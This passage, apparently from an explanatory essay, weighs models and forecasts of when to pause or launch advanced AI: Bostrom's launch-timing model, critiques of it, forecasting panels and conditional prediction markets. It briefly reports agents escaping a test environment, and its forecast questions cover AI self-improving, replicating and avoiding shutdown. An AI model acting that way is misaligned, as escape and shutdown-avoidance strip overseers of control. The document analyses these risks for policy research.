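| 3% discount, and life is twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, for someone who dislikes gambling | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

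These people disagree by more than half a century if safety research is slow, but by less than ten months if it removes half the risk each year. Differences in values therefore matter most to people who are pessimistic about safety research.

The better the life someone expects after launch, the less time they should wait, but only up to a point. With a 3 percent discount rate and research that removes 10 percent of the risk each year, even someone who expected an infinitely good life should wait while the risk is above 34 percent, because they would get that life only if the launch succeeded.

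The reduction in risk that would justify waiting also depends on age and health. By the simplified condition, a healthy 20-year-old facing a 20 percent risk of doom should wait another year if that would lower the risk by 0.06 percentage points. Someone with a 5 percent chance of dying within the year would need a reduction of 4 percentage points. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and the poor may have less to lose, so Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst-off should launch earlier. He rejects the opposite view, that life beyond seventy adds little. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

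### Hurrying to the capability, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system that is capable enough and before they put it into full use, because researchers can then study the real system and get help from it. In his main example, research proceeds for 3.6 months at a rate that would remove 70 percent of the risk in a year. The annual rate then drops to 25 percent for one year, 5 percent for the next five years and 2 percent after that. Research nearly halves the risk in the first 1.3 years, but removes only 23 percent of what is left over the following five.

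The next table gives the best length for a pause that starts once such a system exists. In the model, if the system is still years away, research removes 5 percent of the risk each year until it arrives. People in the model discount the future at 3 percent, expect life to become twice as good, and are averse to risk.

| System arrives | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
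| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Most of these pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because research slows down at those points in the example. Bostrom made up the durations for illustration. The table supports pausing for as long as research is unusually productive, but it doesn't show how long that would be.

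If people could also choose how soon to build the system, the best choice under the model would often be to build it sooner. Someone who puts today's risk at 50 percent and expects the system in 20 years would do best to get it immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." They would face a risk of about 26 percent next year instead of about 10 percent in 21 years.

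The advice assumes that a finished system is harmless until developers deploy it. Gan's model assumes the opposite, and the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July support Gan's assumption. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous when such systems appear. If the death rate doubles at that point, the 1.3-year pause for someone at 20 percent shrinks to 6.6 months.

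Hurrying and then pausing also requires someone who is able to pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for safety work, since this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than most of the pauses in the table. Without the pause, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent and hurries would face that full risk.

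A longer pause would require government action, and Bostrom lists many ways that could go wrong. For example, an exemption for national security could move the work to the military, and a temporary halt could become permanent. So a person could accept his model and still oppose every pause that governments are likely to impose.

Acting on safety tests works better than a fixed pause in all of Bostrom's scenarios, though it doesn't always lower the risk. In one scenario, developers who act on test results wait an average of 3.2 years instead of 1.3, and the average risk at launch falls from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another, they wait 4.2 years instead of 6.3, and the risk rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The outcome is still better in the second case because developers launch early mainly when the tests suggest the system is safe.

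### Humanity's survival and the one-point rule

Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder. Binder asks which launch date would give humanity the best chance of surviving and building a safe superintelligence. The condition for waiting has the same form as the simplified one above, but m is now the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war, wipes out humanity.

That chance is much smaller than a person's chance of dying. If it is 0.1 percent a year and research removes 10 percent of the AI risk annually, humanity should wait until the AI risk is down to about 1 percent. For Lea, who cares about her own lifespan, the same research would justify a launch at 18.6 percent. If the AI risk starts at 50 percent, humanity should wait about 38 years and Lea 9.4. Both calculations can use the same probabilities, because the results differ according to whether humanity's survival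 or Lea's is counted.

Binder concludes from this that sharing safety techniques could increase the danger. A government that puts its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year would launch AI once the risk fell to about 9 percent. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 15 to 8 percent could therefore tempt it to launch when humanity as a whole should keep waiting.

People on a forum have debated a simpler rule, which is to slow AI down only if each year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 percentage point. The simplified condition gives roughly this rule when 1 percent of people die each year and the risk is low, but the rule is too strict when the risk is high. At that death rate, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 8.5 points from 20 percent, 5.3 points from 50 percent, or 2.1 points from 80 percent. The rule requires a cut of more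 than 10 points in every case.

One participant thought that even people who accept the rule should want far more caution than the world is likely to show. They thought a delay of about ten years before building vastly superhuman AI would probably satisfy the rule, especially if AI systems under human control could save lives in the meantime. A huge investment in safety research that delayed nothing would probably satisfy it too. They gave only about a 7 percent chance that the world would come close to the response the rule justifies, but agreed that the rule counts against the much longer pauses that MIRI discusses.

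The earlier figures for Plan A support the same conclusion. If its ten-year delay causes the whole drop in risk from 50 to 15 percent, the risk falls by an average of 3.5 percentage points a year. Someone who cares only about people now alive could therefore support Plan A.

### Future generations

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the paper reckless and says the thought of policymakers reading it gives him nightmares. His first objection is that it leaves out future generations. He thinks the disclaimers let Bostrom argue for speed and then deny recommending it. He also faults Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one that counts future people, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before Bostrom writes it.

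Commenters on LessWrong were as harsh. One compared the paper's moral view to that of a person who doesn't care how many others they kill to avoid dying. Bostrom answered that he doesn't hold the view, but that it might be part of a more plausible one, and that philosophers routinely work out what a position implies. He also thought governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

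The critic's distinction has a large effect on the results. Another commenter changed the model so that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent and research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. Purely self-interested people should launch after about 9 years, at a risk of 32 percent. People willing to make the commenter's fairly small sacrifice should wait almost 22 years, until the risk is about 16 percent, half as high.

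### What people value besides added years

Even if only people alive today count, the future still matters, because they care about it. They may want humanity to continue, or want to live in a world they understand. Many religious and conservative people distrust the pursuit of immortality. Häggström suspects that the average person would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Neither his view nor the paper's opposite view is based on survey evidence.

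The paper discusses concern for relatives, which Bostrom thinks roughly cancels out, because an old person may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and a young person may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This argument covers only concern for people already alive. When a commenter raised the wish that the world not end, Bostrom said it belonged in a separate analysis.

Some readers also thought Bostrom had left out the worst possibility, that a nearly aligned superintelligence might leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it. If a failed launch would be as bad as a successful one would be good, the yearly fall in risk needed to justify waiting drops from 0.8 to 0.3 percentage points at a 20 percent risk and a 1 percent death rate. If the risk is 50 percent or more, any fall would justify waiting.

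Others asked why people should need superintelligence to live longer. Bostrom models longer lives without it but doesn't estimate how likely they are. If new drugs gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old before launch, the best pause at a 50 percent risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 for someone with half the discount rate. He told commenters that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but that it has been slow so far. Readers also proposed cryonics, which means freezing people after death so that future medicine might revive them. Bostrom thought this might already work but that very few people would choose it.

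### Gambling with other people's lives

Häggström criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Nobody could opt out of the launch of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery, so Häggström wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds it. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban, might be too much to ask.

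One commenter tested the first model with a different deal, in which a launch is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be the same as after a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, yet almost anyone would call the deal monstrous. The commenter added that the original gamble is worse than this deal if future generations matter even slightly, because the deal leaves survivors who could rebuild.

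Bostrom replied that the model only calculates when a launch would raise life expectancy and doesn't show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also saw a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing a technology to develop, and noted that some people object to a lottery's unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The commenter answered that large gambles can also be optimal under the more elaborate models, such as the launch at a 32 percent risk. Defending that launch to people who never agreed to it would take more than a calculation of their average lifespan, even if they accepted every probability in the model.

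## Attempts to measure conditional risk with panels and markets

Bostrom and Gan work out what follows from a set of risks, but they assume the size of those risks. A government that wanted to apply the decision rule would need estimates of the probability of catastrophe under each policy. Researchers have tried to get these from panels of forecasters, and supporters of prediction markets would take them from market prices.

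### A workshop on AI policies

In May 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus published the results of a two-day workshop it had held with the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter had just called for a six-month pause. About 20 people took part, including technical AI experts, policy experts and Metaculus's professional forecasters. On average, five or six of them answered each question, and the published figures are medians.

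For rules about software, workshop participants forecast whether AI agents would improve themselves by rewriting their "wrappers", the programs that let a language model act on its own. Participants didn't estimate the risk of catastrophe under any policy.

| Policy | Chance of adoption by 2027 | Chance of self-improvement with the policy | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop models from calling themselves through their programming interface | 7% | 67% | 90% |
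| The same, plus a ban on publishing powerful models for anyone to download | 5% | 60% | 90% |

The participants considered these the most promising policies, but most of the 23-point drop in the chance of self-improvement under the interface rule could be due to the ban, or to other features of worlds that adopt both. If the interface rule is 7 percent likely and both rules together are 5 percent likely, five in seven of the worlds with the interface rule also have the ban. For the average across those worlds to be 67 percent, the chance of self-improvement with the interface rule alone would have to be about 85 percent, only 5 points lower than with no rule. These figures are rounded medians from half a dozen people, so they may not be consistent with each other.

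Converting these figures into a risk difference also requires an estimate of how dangerous this kind of self-improvement is. If, to use an invented figure, it raised the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, a rule that actually made such self-improvement 23 points less likely would lower the risk by 2.3 points.

Participants gave limits on computing power a 15 percent chance of adoption by 2027. They expected such limits to raise the chance of more than ten frontier developers in 2030 from 51 to 68 percent, because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more chips. They thought the slowdown would probably outweigh any extra racing, but didn't estimate the size of either effect. These forecasts seem inconsistent with another from the workshop, that about four developers would be at the frontier when transformative AI arrived, with only a 25 percent chance of more than seven.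 The two questions refer to different dates, which may explain some of the gap.

Participants also forecast how events would change policy. They gave American limits on computing power a 30 percent chance by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10 percent otherwise. To count as moderate, a catastrophe only had to alarm a head of state or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council enough that they made a public statement. The forecasts support the idea that warnings make restrictions more likely, though participants still thought such limits were unlikely after a warning.

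### Skeptics and concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a longer project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

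Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition excludes a loss of control that most people survive. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but their estimates stayed far apart. During the project, the skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

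Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited government and public reactions to AI as a reason. One went from 60 to 30 percent partly because a coordinated slowdown now looked more likely. These participants could have changed their baselines without changing their minds about the danger under any particular policy, as Ada did when she expected governments to agree on a halt. One skeptic thought the size of the estimate should not affect policy, because even a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying was far too high.

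The groups suggested about 250 events that might change their estimates. The researchers turned the best ideas into questions, and participants spent about ten minutes each on most of them and about an hour each on four. Participants estimated how likely each event was by 2030 and what the risk would be if it happened, and the researchers calculated the risk if it didn't.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Skeptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
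|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 21.75% | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 22.2% | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| US law requires testing before release | 80% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
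| Escalating warning shots (ten-minute forecast) | 9% | 37% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (one-hour forecast) | 5% | 17% | 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

The first row directly compares pausing with not pausing. If the pause caused the whole difference, then under the rule for weighing a policy's losses, the concerned group could accept giving up as much as 14 percent of the future's value for it (0.1275 ÷ 0.91), and the skeptics about 0.01 percent. A pause that gave up 1 percent would then be worthwhile for the concerned group but far above the skeptics' limit.

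But participants probably didn't attribute the whole difference to the pause itself. In Gan's standard case, six months of safety research removes about 40 percent of the later hazard, which would reduce a risk of 21.75 percent to about 14 percent, not 9. Some of the remaining difference could come from pauses that last longer than six months, and some from what an enforced international pause would reveal about governments. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants considered what each event would reveal about the world, so they decline to say whether participants thought a particular event would be good or bad in itself.

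The skeptics' small reduction has another possible explanation. Many of them expect AI to become very powerful eventually, but not before 2100, so slower development makes them more confident that the danger will come after that date. Their median year for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the death of half of humanity, the median estimates were 30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. The table counts only catastrophes before 2100, so a pause that delayed one from 2099 to 2101 would appear to have prevented it.

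### When a warning lowers the estimate

Escalating warning shots are two separate events in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. In the ten-minute forecasts, such events would raise the concerned group's estimate from about 23 to 37 percent, but in the one-hour forecasts they would lower it to 17 percent. The skeptics' estimate would rise in both sets of forecasts.

Mass deaths could reasonably raise the forecast risk, because they would be evidence that AI is dangerous and poorly controlled, or lower it, because they could frighten governments into acting. The researchers may have worded the longer version more strictly, and so few people answered that a couple of them could have moved the median. Still, a policymaker who had only the quick forecast would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who had only the slow one. More time might also have changed the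 forecasts on the pause question, which forecasters spent ten minutes on.

These answers also suggest that agreeing on a conditional pause would be harder than it was for Jana and Karim, who expected the same risk once the warning sign appeared. If evaluators found that AI could replicate and avoid shutdown, the concerned group would put the risk at 25 percent and the skeptics at 1 percent, which is ten times the skeptics' usual estimate but still 24 points below the concerned group's. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning whether evaluators find this would on average close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant, even though this was one of the best questions they found for bringing the groups together.

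### How informative a question is

The institute scores questions by their value of information, which is how much the answer would change a person's estimate on average. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will replicate and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7 percent. For a change from an estimate p to an estimate q, the size of the update is

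q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The score is the average of the two updates, weighted by how likely Alice thinks each answer is. With base-10 logarithms, it is 0.0045. A perfect question, whose answer would settle whether the catastrophe will happen, would score 0.217, so this one scores about 2 percent of the maximum. Because the score uses logarithms, a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts for much more than its size in percentage points suggests.

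An event's score doesn't show whether it would be a good policy. The six-month pause ranked 22nd of 37 questions for the concerned group, with a median of 0.27 percent of the maximum, although the group's estimate of risk was less than half as high if the pause happened. The pause scored low because the group gave it a 5 percent chance of happening. The score is meant for someone waiting to see what happens. A government that can bring about the pause should ignore how unlikely the forecasters thought it was, just as it can ignore the weights in a baseline.

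In a related project, the institute tested a way to find better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, who named events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI. Each event had to be at least 10 percent likely, given any earlier events on the same branch. The events form a tree in which, for example, one branch covers the case where AI has taken control of people's bank accounts and another covers the case where it hasn't.

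The researchers wrote 75 questions from these interviews, and eight superforecasters answered them. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The popular questions were a fairly weak baseline, because people don't choose questions on those platforms for how informative they are about extinction.

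The top-scoring question, at 6.3 percent of the maximum, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. It combines how dangerous AI is with how well people handle it, so a government can't learn from it how much a better response would help. Metaculus later asked about the response separately in *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), where 22 forecasters gave a 69 percent chance that policy would be insufficient after such a disaster. This is a forecast of how governments would behave, and it doesn't compare the policies open to them.

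The Forecasting Research Institute lists conditional forecasts about policy among its activities in *About FRI*. It also runs a three-year expert panel called LEAP, whose members, according to Longterm Wiki, make thousands of forecasts each month on topics such as AI benchmarks, jobs and scientific discoveries. Forecasts like these can help people judge when dangerous systems might arrive, but they don't estimate the risk under a pause or under continued development.

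### Vague policies and distant outcomes

An "enforced international agreement" to pause could cover chip production or only large training runs. Greenblatt's 2023 estimates for two kinds of pause differ by 22 points, and forecasters who imagine different agreements are answering different questions. For events with no clear test, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" that would decide the answer by judgment. A council could settle whether a treaty counted as a pause, but forecasters would still have to guess in advance what it would accept.

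Catastrophe is a clear enough outcome, but forecasts of it resolve too late to be scored in time to be useful. The Metaculus series *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs the institute's question about human survival with four of its warning signs and runs until July 2100. Most of today's forecasters will never learn how accurate they were, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts.

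*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict what other skilled forecasters will say, so organizers can score them within weeks. This rewards careful thought only if the other forecasters also think carefully, because panelists who share a mistake will score well for repeating it. The choice of panel also matters, since a forecaster would score well by answering 0.12 percent if predicting the skeptics' median, but 20 percent if predicting the concerned group's.

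Short-term results could also show which forecasters to trust. Most of the collaboration's questions resolve in 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how much accuracy by then should count in favor of a forecaster's estimate for 2100. Most research on forecasting skill concerns political events no more than two years away. Correctly predicting AI capabilities also doesn't show that a forecaster is right about what a pause would do, especially if no pause happens.

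A median can also hide wide disagreement within a small group. The concerned participants' final estimates ranged from 2.4 to 55 percent. Medians for separate questions may be inconsistent with each other. In the ten-minute forecast about AI replicating and avoiding shutdown, the concerned group's median risk was 20 percent if this happened and 12 percent if it didn't. The group began at 25 percent, which is higher than any weighted average of those two numbers. Subtracting one median from another can therefore produce a risk difference that no panel member believes.

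A decision maker may learn more from one forecaster's complete set of answers. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that people take someone else's list of important events and fill in their own probabilities. Someone could do this with Gan's model by keeping its structure and changing its value for the productivity of safety research.

Others doubt that single probabilities suit the subject. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not chance. It describes a six-sided die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The probability of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and the essay recommends reporting both ends.

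Giving a range is more honest, but it can hide a difference that people know. In the earlier treaty example, the risk is 10 or 40 percent with a treaty and 15 or 45 percent without one, depending on how competent governments are. The ranges mostly overlap, yet the treaty lowers the risk by 5 points in either case. A panel meant to help a government choose would have to ask for the difference directly.

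### Conditional markets and drawing lots

A conditional prediction market cancels all trades and returns the money if its condition isn't met. Suppose one contract is conditional on governments signing the treaty and another on their not signing it. Each pays $1 if its condition is met and a catastrophe happens. If traders understood the treaty example perfectly and cared only about expected profit, the first contract would cost about 16 cents and the second about 39 cents, although signing lowers the risk by only 5 percentage points.

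Randomizing the decision would solve this problem. Governments could draw lots, with a 1 percent chance of imposing the treaty, a 1 percent chance of forbidding it, and a 98 percent chance of deciding as usual. The first contract would count only if the draw imposed the treaty, and the second only if the draw forbade it. Because the draw wouldn't depend on how competent governments are, the prices would be 31 and 36 cents, and the gap would equal the treaty's true effect.

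The United States and China seem very unlikely to let a draw decide whether they adopt a treaty, since they might have to accept one they didn't want or give up one they did. If traders expected either country to ignore the result, the prices would no longer measure the treaty's effect. Governments might also enforce an imposed treaty badly, so prices based on one would be a poor guide to the effect of a treaty they had chosen.

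Traders would have little reason to take part. Each contract would have a 99 percent chance of being cancelled, so a trader who found one mispriced by 5 cents could expect to earn a twentieth of a cent. A larger lottery would make trading more worthwhile, but it would make a random decision more likely. Traders' money would also be tied up for a long time. At 5 percent interest, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth about 3 cents today.

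Even without these difficulties, the price wouldn't equal the risk, because a trader who dies in the catastrophe can't spend the payout. Someone who believed that catastrophe was 36 percent likely would be foolish to pay 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar only if it happens. A market could use an earlier outcome instead, such as whether AI learns to avoid shutdown by 2030, but such outcomes are weak evidence about the final risk. For half of the concerned participants in the collaboration, even the best question in the set was at most about 5 percent as informative as a perfect one, and for half of the skeptics it was at most about 10 percent as informative.

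Drawing lots is more practical for smaller decisions. An AI company could choose at random which of its safety teams get early access to a new model or extra computing power, then compare how many faults each team finds and fixes. After enough trials, the company would have some evidence about how productive safety research is, which is what Farah and Gus disagree about. It would still have to judge how much those fixes would reduce the danger from systems that nobody has built yet.
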